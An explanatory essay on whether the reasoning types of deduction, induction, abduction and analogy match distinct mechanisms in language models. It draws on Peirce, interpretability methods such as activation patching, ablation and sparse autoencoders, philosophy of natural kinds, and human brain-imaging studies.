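# Do human categories of reasoning match the mechanisms inside language models?

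## The four kinds of reasoning and the parts of a language model

Philosophers and psychologists commonly sort reasoning into four types: deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark comparison of human and machine reasoning, gives the standard account, in which Aristotle distinguished deduction from induction and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added abduction in the nineteenth century. Researchers still use these labels to describe what computers can do. For example, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language model abilities, has separate entries for deductive, inductive and analogical reasoning.

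A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Current models solve problems of all four types, but their success doesn't show how they do it. Each type of reasoning may have its own machinery inside the model, so that a researcher could distinguish the parts that carry out deduction from those that carry out analogy. Or the labels may describe tasks and arguments, while the model divides its work in some other way. One possibility is a division by subject matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this with 46 tasks that share neurons mostly within a content domain. The model might also divide its work into small operations that many kinds of problem need, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

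*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer range of possibilities. Different abilities could draw on one broadly shared resource, on specialised mechanisms, or on distributed patterns of activity from which the model selects whatever structure the task requires. More than one of these could be partly true, but they predict different results when a researcher tries to isolate a single ability by interfering with the model.

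### Peirce's beans

In August 1878 Peirce, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, built three of the four types out of the same three statements about a bag of beans:

- Rule: every bean in this bag is white.
- Case: these beans came out of this bag.
- Result: these beans are white.

Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. For example, someone draws a handful of beans from a bag, sees that they are all white, and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction, which Peirce then called "hypothesis", goes from the rule and the result to the case. For example, someone sees a handful of white beans on a table, finds that one of the bags nearby holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from that bag.

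Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Induction can fail because the bag may have black beans at the bottom, and abduction can fail because the handful on the table may have come from somewhere else. Peirce thought abduction was weaker and bolder than induction, because it often concludes something of a different kind from what anyone has observed. In his example, people in 1878 had seen documents and monuments relating to Napoleon but had never seen him, and they inferred that he had existed because nothing else would explain that evidence.

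Most authors now quote Peirce's later account of abduction. In this account, someone observes a surprising fact that would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, splits the process into a stage that generates candidate explanations and a stage that selects the best one. The split matters for experiments because a multiple-choice question tests only selection.

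Peirce also made an early version of the claim that categories of reasoning match underlying mechanisms. He held that his types of inference correspond to different physiological processes: induction to forming a habit, abduction to replacing a tangle of feelings with a single stronger one, and deduction to paying attention. The essay includes no measurements to support this.

### Analogy, and a prompt of each type

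The usual modern definition of analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which separates attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (a planet revolves around the sun). An analogy pairs the objects of a familiar case (the base) with those of a less familiar one (the target), drops the attributes and carries the relations across. If base objects b1 and b2 correspond to target objects t1 and t2, then R(b1, b2) becomes R(t1, t2). Comparing the atom to the solar system therefore means that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

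The analogy also leaves out some relations. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only "more massive than" carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, unlike temperature, is part of the system of forces that keeps the planet in orbit.

A language model could receive each reasoning type as a short text to continue:

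| Reasoning type | Prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bird in the aviary is a finch. Pip is a bird in the aviary. So Pip is a | finch |
| Induction | 3 gives 9, 5 gives 15, 8 gives | 24 |
| Abduction | No web page will load on the laptop or the phone. The most likely reason is that | the Wi-Fi is down |
| Analogy | Horse is to donkey as wolf is to | fox |

The analogy prompt is a standard item from early psychological research, which Gentner (2025) recounts in *Analogy*. The Wi-Fi case is adapted from an example by Salimi and colleagues.

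Even prompts this simple mix kinds of reasoning. To answer "24", a model has to arrive at a rule (multiply by three) and then apply it to a new number, and Peirce called applying a rule deduction. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical study of analogy in transformers, finds that most existing benchmarks mix induction and abduction. Authors also disagree about where one kind of reasoning ends and another begins. Gentner calls analogy an inductive process, while Peirce in 1878 classed some inferences from resemblance as hypothesis.

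### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing models, write a layer's work as two additions. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing x for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

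- x′ = x + attention(x)
- x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Each layer adds to the stream, so the final stream is a sum of contributions from all the components. A researcher can therefore ask how much a single component pushed the model towards "finch".

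The attention step consists of many attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and what to copy from there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A type of head called an induction head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and brings forward the word that followed it, making "Sally" the likely continuation. It is an open empirical question whether such heads have much to do with induction in Peirce's sense, despite their name.

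The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the model's neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Two tasks can therefore activate the same neuron for different reasons, which complicates any comparison of reasoning types.

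None of these parts is a mechanism by itself. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and their organisation. A list of neurons that are active during deduction gives only the parts. A circuit is closer to a mechanism because it is a small subnetwork, including its connections, that is responsible for a behaviour.

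### How researchers look inside

The most direct methods change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as the aviary prompt above and a copy with "sparrow" in place of "finch". The researcher then runs the sparrow prompt again, but replaces the output of one component with the value it had on the finch prompt. If the answer shifts towards "finch", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

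The experiment's results depend on the pair of prompts. Swapping finch for sparrow identifies components that carry information about the kind of bird. To find the components that connect Pip to the rule, the researcher would need a different contrast, such as moving Pip out of the aviary. Zhang and colleagues list this sensitivity to the chosen contrast as a main limitation of circuit discovery. Another limitation is the amount of computation required, since every component tested needs its own run. Attribution patching reduces this to two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. It uses gradients (measures of how the output responds to tiny changes) to estimate the effect for all components. The estimates can be wrong, so researchers normally confirm the top candidates with real patching.

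Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or an average value, then measures how far performance falls. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues silenced neurons selectively active for Chinese, and the model switched to English. A similar test for reasoning would silence a set of "deduction neurons" and check whether the model fails at syllogisms but still completes analogies.

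A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "deductive" or "inductive", from the model's internal activations without changing them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, as Sawant and Krejčí stress. The probe may also be relying on some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

Researchers can build steering vectors from the same labelled prompts. They average the model's activations over prompts of one kind, subtract the average over prompts of another kind, and add the resulting vector, multiplied by some strength, to the residual stream while the model is writing. A change in behaviour shows that the direction has a causal influence on it. But if the direction is entangled with other concepts, the intervention changes those too.

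Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a learned set, typically 16 to 128 times as large as the vector. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing the original vector and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable concept. The reconstruction is never perfect, though, and small errors can add up until the features misrepresent what the model computes. Related newer methods include transcoders, which learn sparse features for the step from a component's input to its output, and methods that use a language model to describe activations in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*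 (2026) reviews both.

Representational similarity analysis came from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how it characterises a brain region or a computational model by the distances between its responses to different stimuli. For 100 reasoning problems, that gives a 100-by-100 table of how differently the model represents each pair. The researcher compares this table with one derived from a theory, for example a theory that places all deductions close together and far from all analogies. The method can show that a model's internal arrangement resembles the inherited categories, but it can't show that the arrangement affects the model's answers.

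### The proposal that distinct reasoning has distinct pathways

In *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that specialised and possibly modular computational pathways support distinct reasoning procedures in large models. The paper proposes research and reviews earlier work but reports no new experiments. They ask whether researchers can find distinct circuits for different types of reasoning, how far those circuits overlap, how they differ when a model succeeds and when it fails, and whether a general reasoning mechanism exists across language, vision, audio and video.

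Their list has eight kinds of reasoning: deductive, causal, compositional, abductive, mathematical and arithmetic, analogical and inductive (as a single entry), geometric and spatial, and meta-reasoning (a system's assessment of its own knowledge and errors). They call the list pragmatic and incomplete, and concede that its entries overlap. A bigger problem for testing the hypothesis is that the list classifies reasoning in two ways. Deduction is a form of inference, while arithmetic and spatial reasoning are defined largely by subject, so a geometric proof is both deductive and spatial. If a study found separate circuits for "deductive" and "spatial" problems, it would be hard to tell whether the difference was due to the form of inference or the subject.

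Hoveyda and colleagues also observed that most existing work studies one model on one reasoning task, often in a single modality, as their table of earlier studies shows. The table covers arithmetic, multi-hop questions (which require chaining several facts), multiple-choice answering, logical tasks and a few others, and nine of the entries used activation patching. None of the tasks is labeled as induction, abduction or analogy. Such studies could show how a model solves a particular problem but could hardly show whether two types of reasoning share mechanisms.

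### What depends on the answer

If deduction has its own mechanism in a language model, a circuit that researchers trace on one set of syllogisms should also be active when the model solves logic puzzles and multi-hop questions, so they would not have to start over for each dataset. Someone who wanted to make deduction more reliable would know which components to train or steer, and could expect the model's analogical reasoning to stay the same.

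If labels such as "deduction" fit only the tasks, a circuit found on one syllogism dataset would support a claim about that dataset and perhaps similar ones, and calling it "the deduction circuit" would be misleading. The circuit would still be a real part of the model, but researchers would need other evidence to predict where else it operates. Overlap between circuits may be a better guide than the name of the task. In arithmetic, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links a model's ability to generalize across formats to the circuits those formats share.

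Sawant and Krejčí describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They argue that if this were false, every network could have its own procedure for the same task, and the search for circuits would become unmanageable. Searching within a single model would be similarly difficult if the model used a different procedure for every new deduction problem.

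Salimi and colleagues warn that high accuracy on an abduction benchmark does not establish that a model is inferring explanations. They call for work on the circuits that distinguish true abduction from other forms of inference, but this work can provide a test only if abduction has its own circuits.

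## Deciding beforehand what would count as a match

Any two circuits in a language model will probably share some components and differ in others. A researcher who sees the results before defining a match can call the shared components "the reasoning mechanism", or can treat the differences as proof that each type of reasoning has its own mechanism. To avoid this, researchers have to decide in advance which results would show that the four reasoning types match mechanisms in the model, and which would show that they don't.

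### Natural kinds

The idea that categories can match the world is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates recommends dividing things into classes "where the natural joints are", rather than breaking parts as a bad carver would. Philosophers call a category that follows such natural divisions a natural kind. Gold is a natural kind, but "things that weigh more than a kilogram" is not.

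Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains why the difference matters, using a problem that John Locke faced in the seventeenth century. Suppose every tested sample of a substance has had some power because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the same power in the next sample only if we have reason to think its structure is similar, and an arbitrary category gives us none. Likewise, finding a circuit at work in every tested example of deduction gives us no reason to expect it in the next example if "deduction" is an arbitrary category with respect to the model's mechanisms.

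For Boyd, a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, and its members don't have to share a strict definition. Researchers have to discover what belongs in it. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) explains that Boyd proposed an underlying mechanism that keeps the properties together. For deduction, the cluster might be that a model's scores on different deductive problems rise and fall together and that training on some of them improves the rest, both of which a shared mechanism would explain.

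On this view, categories should be revised to fit mechanisms. If schizophrenia turned out to have two mechanisms, psychiatrists should split it into two disorders, and if major and minor depression turned out to share one, they should merge them. Memory researchers have already made such a split. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) recounts the case of H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. Afterward, he could still learn new skills but could no longer retain new facts or events. Researchers concluded from this case and from animal studies that memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds.

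Craver also shows that the rule has limits. Either kidney can fail without the other, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Two mechanisms justify splitting one kind into two only if they also differ in the situations that engage them or in how they came about.

### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Counting mechanisms is harder than this rule implies. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. If so, mechanisms can't provide a fully objective test of which categories are real. Onishi and Serpico divide this objection into three problems, all of which arise in language models.

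One choice is which components to count as part of the mechanism. In the prompt about Pip the finch, some attention heads might connect Pip to the rule about the aviary, while other components recognise "Pip" as a name or help to produce a grammatical noun. A researcher who wants to know how the model applies the rule would treat those other components as background, but one who wants to know why it answers with a noun at all would include them.

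Researchers also have to decide how abstractly to describe a mechanism. One example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as when 7 + 8 gives 3 on a clock face. Earlier researchers found that some small transformers trained on this task place the numbers on a circle and add their angles, while others average the two positions. They called these "clock" and "pizza" circuits and counted them as different mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, a looser version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact version identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each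 group of neurons favours a set of possible answers, and the output is the number that best fits all the sets. Whether the networks contain one mechanism or two therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

The remaining problem is that causes and mechanisms don't always correspond one to one. Late syphilis can produce different symptoms through different processes in the body, so a doctor would count one disease when classifying by cause but several when classifying by current process. A researcher could likewise sort circuits by the training that produced them or by what they do now.

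The question is still meaningful, because convention affects where a researcher draws the edge of a circuit but not how much accuracy the model loses when the researcher ablates that circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Comparing types of reasoning this way means choosing the purpose, components and level of detail beforehand and keeping them the same for every type.

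### Three meanings of "deduction"

Researchers also have to decide what they are trying to match. "Deduction" can name three things:

- a relation between statements, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion
- a task, in which someone has to find or assess a conclusion that follows from the premises
- a process, meaning whatever a person or model does to get from the premises to an answer

A claim about mechanisms is a claim about the process that produces an answer. In a deductive task, the conclusion follows from the premises whether or not anyone is thinking about it, and a model can reach that conclusion in many ways. It could answer that Pip is a finch because "finch" is the only species in the prompt.

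*Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) makes the classic case for distinguishing implication from inference. Implication is a relation between statements. For example, "p" and "if p then q" imply "q", a pattern called modus ponens. Inference is the process of revising one's beliefs, and modus ponens doesn't determine which revision to make. Suppose someone believes that a café is open, and that if it's open its lights are on. Then they see that the lights are off. They should give up one of the two beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on. Even an acceptable conclusion may not be worth adding, because a finite mind that added every one would fill up with trivial consequences of what it already believes.

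Harman also held that human inference is, in a sense, always inference to the best explanation, which is close to what most authors now call abduction. If he is right, people might use a single process for deductive and abductive tasks, even though the logical relations in those tasks are quite different. Harman was writing about human belief, and it isn't clear that a model completing a prompt revises anything comparable. Still, the logical form of a problem does not determine the steps a system takes to solve it. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes it as an open question whether people use different processes for deduction and induction, or whether the two are only different kinds of problem.

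### Valid conclusions as by-products

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) shows how a model could give valid conclusions without any process that tracks validity. It covers base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Its example is a hypothetical model with just two circuits, both of which earlier researchers had found in real models. One finds the names in a text, suppresses any name that has appeared twice, and outputs the one that is left. The other is the induction head, which copied "Sally" after "Aunt" in the earlier example.

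Suppose the prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". "Ann" appears twice, so the first circuit outputs "Sam" and the second continues with "made dinner", which is a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is instead "Sam made dinner.", the same two circuits output "Ann had lunch". This doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

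Chan and colleagues then tested 13 real base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 matching prompts of the invalid form. On most prompts of both forms, most of the models gave the conclusion that the copying pattern predicts. A few, notably a small Gemma model, did so less often on the invalid prompts. But the researchers read the outputs and found that these models tended to produce near-copies, with the wrong tense or a mixture of the two predicates, instead of avoiding the fallacy.

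The experiment measured only outputs, so it doesn't show that these models use the two circuits. A model that treated "if" as "if and only if" would also give both conclusions, and both would be valid under that reading. Still, the experiment shows that correct answers to modus ponens prompts are very weak evidence of deduction. A researcher tracing a deduction circuit should therefore include an invalid counterpart to each valid prompt and check whether the circuit responds differently to it.

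The paper argues more broadly that base models learn to produce plausible text, which includes mistakes, such as the wrong answers that textbooks print in order to correct them. A wrong answer from a base model may therefore not be a failed attempt at a right one. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume that mechanisms in base models carry over to models trained to follow instructions. All five mechanistic studies they list as representative used only base models.

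But they may distinguish the two sorts of model too sharply. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an older model that does follow instructions, counted letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Plausibility can evidently still distort answers after a model has learned to follow instructions. It would be safer to trace circuits in both versions of a model than to assume that the circuits are the same or different.

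### Choosing a level

Even two researchers who agree to study the process could be looking for different things. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits the rules of shopping: for example, the order of the items shouldn't change the total.
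- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. A cash register might use decimal digits and carry whenever a column exceeds 9.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the cash register, with a brain in place of wires and transistors.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, since many algorithms can perform one computation and many devices can run one algorithm. The four reasoning types are mostly computational descriptions, because they specify how a conclusion should relate to the information given. Circuits are sets of components, and Ku and colleagues place activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. The claimed match therefore skips the algorithmic level in between. Two deduction circuits could have no heads in common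 and still run the same algorithm, as the child and the cash register do, or they could share many heads that take part in different algorithms.

Comparing components is still the practical place to start, but it is better to compare steps too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Only the second kind supports a claim about the algorithm. If two deduction circuits use different heads, a researcher should check whether they share the same steps before concluding that the model has two ways of deducing.

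### Four tests

A researcher could use four tests to decide whether reasoning types match mechanisms:

1. Tasks of the same type share components across formats. The circuit for deduction should be largely the same for syllogisms about birds, "if-then" puzzles and arguments in symbols.
2. Tasks of different types share fewer components. Deduction and analogy circuits should overlap less than two deduction circuits do, when the tasks are similar in length, wording, difficulty and subject.
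3. Ablation gives a double dissociation. Disabling the deduction circuit should harm deduction and spare analogy, and disabling the analogy circuit should do the reverse.
4. The grouping predicts new tasks better than rival groupings. Given a task that played no part in forming the groups, its reasoning type should predict which components it uses better than its content domain, format or difficulty does.

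A model could pass some of these tests without a real match. If all the deduction problems were about numbers and all the analogies were about animals, a model might pass the first and third tests because it has separate circuits for numbers and animals. The second test avoids this problem by comparing tasks on similar subjects, and the fourth would reveal it if the new tasks included analogies about numbers. The fourth test also meets Boyd's requirement that a kind should support predictions about unseen cases. Rival groupings should have about the same number of groups to make the comparison fair, because finer groupings can fit a set of tasks more closely without revealing anything about the model.

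Double dissociation also has a weakness, because it shows that two abilities can fail separately but doesn't prove that they have separate machinery. Craver notes a 1995 result by Plaut showing that two categories of memory can be disrupted independently even though they share one neural network.

Together the tests can distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Result that would show it |
|---|---|
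| Match | Circuits overlap much more within a type than between types, ablation gives a double dissociation, and reasoning type is the best predictor for new tasks |
| One type split over several mechanisms | Deduction circuits from different formats overlap little and go through different stages, and disabling one leaves deduction in the other formats intact |
| Several types served by one mechanism | Deduction and analogy circuits overlap as much as two deduction circuits do, and disabling either harms both types |
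| Lines that cross | Deduction about numbers shares more with induction about numbers than with deduction about people, and content domain or some other grouping predicts new tasks better |

Researchers need to test every reasoning type in every content domain to detect whether the boundaries between mechanisms cut across the human categories. Outcomes can also be mixed, for example if deduction has its own mechanism while induction and analogy share one.

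### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads. A researcher traces a circuit of 100 heads for deduction and another of 100 heads for analogy, and finds that 20 heads belong to both. The Jaccard overlap is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 20 / (100 + 100 − 20) = 20/180 ≈ 0.11

If the researcher had picked both sets at random, each head in the first would have a one in ten chance of being in the second. The sets would then share about 10 of their 190 distinct heads, a ratio of about 0.05. They would rarely share as many as 20, because the standard deviation is only about 3 heads. The two circuits therefore overlap more than chance would predict, although 80 of the 100 heads in each are absent from the other.

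The researcher can't yet tell from this number whether the types have different mechanisms. She also needs a second deduction circuit, from problems in another format. If it shares 60 heads with the first, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and deduction looks like a real group. If it shares only 22, their overlap is 0.12, and the two deduction circuits are hardly more alike than the deduction and analogy circuits.

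Whether a raw score is above chance also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random sets of 300 heads would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.18, so a score of 0.18 between circuits of that size is no better than chance, though it could be for smaller circuits. Differences in size also limit the score. Even if a circuit of 20 heads lies entirely inside one of 100, their overlap is only 0.20. Random sets are a weak baseline, because some heads may be useful for almost any text. Overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task, such as completing a common phrase, is a stricter one.

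Next the researcher disables each circuit and measures accuracy on both types of problem. In this invented example, guessing would score 50% on the deduction problems, which ask whether an argument is valid, and 25% on the analogies, which offer four options.

| Circuit disabled | Deduction accuracy | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Deduction | 52% | 77% |
| Analogy | 86% | 41% |

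Disabling the deduction circuit lowers the model's deduction score by 38 points, to near chance, and its analogy score by only 3. Disabling the analogy circuit lowers the analogy score by 39 points and the deduction score by 4, so the two results form a double dissociation. Both ablations remove the 20 shared heads, so the small losses on the other task suggest that neither task depends heavily on those heads, unless other heads compensate for their removal.

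If disabling the analogy circuit had cut deduction to 55% as well, the result would be harder to interpret. Deduction might use the analogy circuit along with some parts of its own, or it might be easier to disrupt. The researcher could check by disabling 100 random heads from the same layers. If that also severely impaired deduction but not analogy, the second explanation would be more likely.

Even the clean result in the table has another possible explanation, because the two sets of problems differ in format. One circuit might handle yes-or-no judgements and the other multiple choice, whatever type of reasoning the problems need. The researcher could test this by rewriting the deduction problems with four options and disabling the deduction circuit again. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the circuit would be specific to the original format.

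## Checking whether the categories hold up in people

Philosophers and psychologists created the four reasoning types to describe people. If people don't have a separate process for each type, we have less reason to expect separate processes in a model trained on human writing, and the human brain would be a poor guide to the model's mechanisms.

### Philosophers disagree about the boundaries

The sharpest disagreement is over whether induction and abduction are distinct. In 1965 Harman argued that induction, or generalising from examples, is a special case of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. On this view, someone who draws a handful of white beans from a bag should conclude that all the beans in it are white only if this explains the handful better than the alternatives, such as a shopkeeper having put the white beans on top. Salimi and colleagues note that Harman named simplicity,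 plausibility and scope as marks of a good explanation but declined to say exactly what they involve.

John Stuart Mill had drawn the boundary differently in *A System of Logic* (1843), where "induction" included the search for causes, for example by comparing a case in which an effect occurs with a similar case in which it doesn't. Many authors would now call some of this abduction. In 2000 the computer scientists Peter Flach and Antonis Kakas collected the rival positions in a book of essays. Some contributors sided with Harman. Others distinguished abduction from induction, arguing that abduction uses general knowledge to explain a particular observation, while induction produces that knowledge.

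Peirce's usage also shifted. According to Salimi and colleagues, he described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one, though most scholars think he mainly meant forming. Harman's account is mostly about choosing. Peirce later said that abduction only suggests that something may be so, while induction shows that it is. On that definition, thinking that the Wi-Fi might be at fault is abduction, and testing the idea with a third device is induction. A researcher could therefore find separate mechanisms for "induction" and "abduction" under one definition and a single mechanism under another.

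Some ways of sorting inferences don't start from the inherited types. Sileno and Dessalles (2025), in *Exploring structures of inferential mechanisms through simplistic digital circuits*, imagine circuits built only from AND and OR gates. Something is a mammal if it is a dog or a cat, which they class as generalisation. They connect abduction with the reverse step, from "mammal" to whichever of "dog" or "cat" fits best. They call the scheme speculative, but in it abduction is closer to generalisation in reverse than to a separate type.

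### One process or two

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about deduction. In *Inductive Reasoning*, Heit considers how induction might be defined by its relation to deduction. One possibility is that people assess arguments in two ways, asking either whether the conclusion must follow or how well the premises support it. Another is that they judge only an argument's strength, and call it valid if it is strong enough.

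To test this, researchers give two groups of people the same arguments. One group judges whether each conclusion necessarily follows, and the other judges whether it is plausible given the premises. Because the arguments are identical, their wording and subject can't explain any difference between the groups' answers.

The psychologist Lance Rips used this design in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*. The important comparison is between arguments like these:

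- If a car hits a wall, it speeds up. This car hits a wall. So it speeds up.
- This car hits a wall. So it stops.

The argument that the car speeds up is valid but absurd, and the argument that it stops is invalid but sensible. If people had only one scale of strength, the same argument should win more approval under both instructions. Rips instead found that people judged the valid argument correct more often than the sensible one, but judged the sensible one strong more often.

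Heit and Caren Rotello later reported a milder difference. Validity had more effect on deductive judgements, while similarity between the premises and the conclusion had more effect on inductive ones. They also favoured two processes. But a single scale can make validity look more important in deduction if people simply demand more strength before they call an argument valid. For example, suppose that the strength of valid arguments varies around 2 and that of invalid arguments around 0, both following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

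| Judgement | Strength required | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −1 | 100% | 84% | 16 points |
| Deduction | 1 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

Validity seems to matter four times as much in deduction, although only the threshold has changed.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, compared one-process and two-process models of reasoning. For each model, they worked out which combinations of rises and falls in acceptance rates it could not produce, then checked whether those combinations appeared in the data. The only testable model the data did not rule out had a single scale of argument strength and separate thresholds for induction and deduction.

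Rips's reversal is harder to explain with a single scale, though a single scale could still produce it if one kind of argument varied much more in strength than the other. The judgement experiments therefore haven't established that deduction and induction use different processes. They also leave out a large part of induction, because participants assess finished arguments and never have to come up with a rule.

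### Brain activity during induction and deduction

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...*, did ask people to come up with rules. Their main question was whether people reason in language, but they also compared induction with deduction. They scanned 29 adults with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each participant did some of three tasks:

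- For induction, 17 people saw one list of digits turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and guessed the rule. They had eight attempts per rule, with feedback. The researchers then revealed the rule and asked them to apply it to two more lists.
- For deduction, 23 people judged whether conclusions followed. The easy problems used modus ponens. The hard ones used modus tollens, as in "If the cup is full, it isn't red. The cup is red. So it isn't full." Half the problems used made-up words.
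- For matrix reasoning, 17 people picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. The hard problems needed both induction and deduction, while people could solve the easy ones by eye.

For each task, the researchers subtracted brain activity in the easier condition from activity in the harder one, within two networks they had located separately in each person. The language network responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task.

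| Comparison | Language network | Multiple-demand network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule minus applying it | Small increase | Strong increase (P < 0.001) |
| Hard syllogisms minus easy ones | No reliable change | No reliable change (P > 0.48) |
| Hard patterns minus easy ones | No reliable change | Strong increase (P < 0.001) |

The researchers couldn't detect an effect of hard syllogisms on the multiple-demand network (P > 0.48), but this doesn't prove there was none. When they searched the whole brain, they found several other frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the hard syllogisms than to the easy ones.

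It is less clear whether those areas are specific to deduction. *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 16 people, in which two left frontal regions responded to harder deduction but only weakly to induction. That would suggest a separate system for each. But a preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a frontal network, distinct from the multiple-demand network, that responds robustly during both deduction and induction. It also responds during matrix problems, multiplication and division. If this network includes the deduction areas, then deduction and induction share a mechanism, though induction also uses the multiple-demand network.

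Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the language areas. Both had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in a simple sentence. But S.A. found 19 of 25 list rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither man's performance differed significantly from that of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of matrix reasoning they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

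The results come from only two patients, but they are strong evidence that adults can do induction without much use of grammar. They aren't evidence that induction is separate from deduction, because the syllogisms the patients couldn't do were verbal, and matrix problems need both types of reasoning.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the type of inference

The induction task used digits and the deduction task used sentences. To find a list rule, people also had to make guesses, remember which had failed and use feedback, none of which the syllogisms required. Kean and colleagues think both the content of the problems and the mental operations they need may contribute to the difference in brain activity.

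The subtractions are also a problem. For induction, the researchers compared finding a rule with applying one, which Peirce would have called deduction. For deduction, they compared hard deductions with easy ones, which cancelled out any activity common to all deductions. The multiple-demand network could be equally active in easy and hard syllogisms, and this comparison would not detect it.

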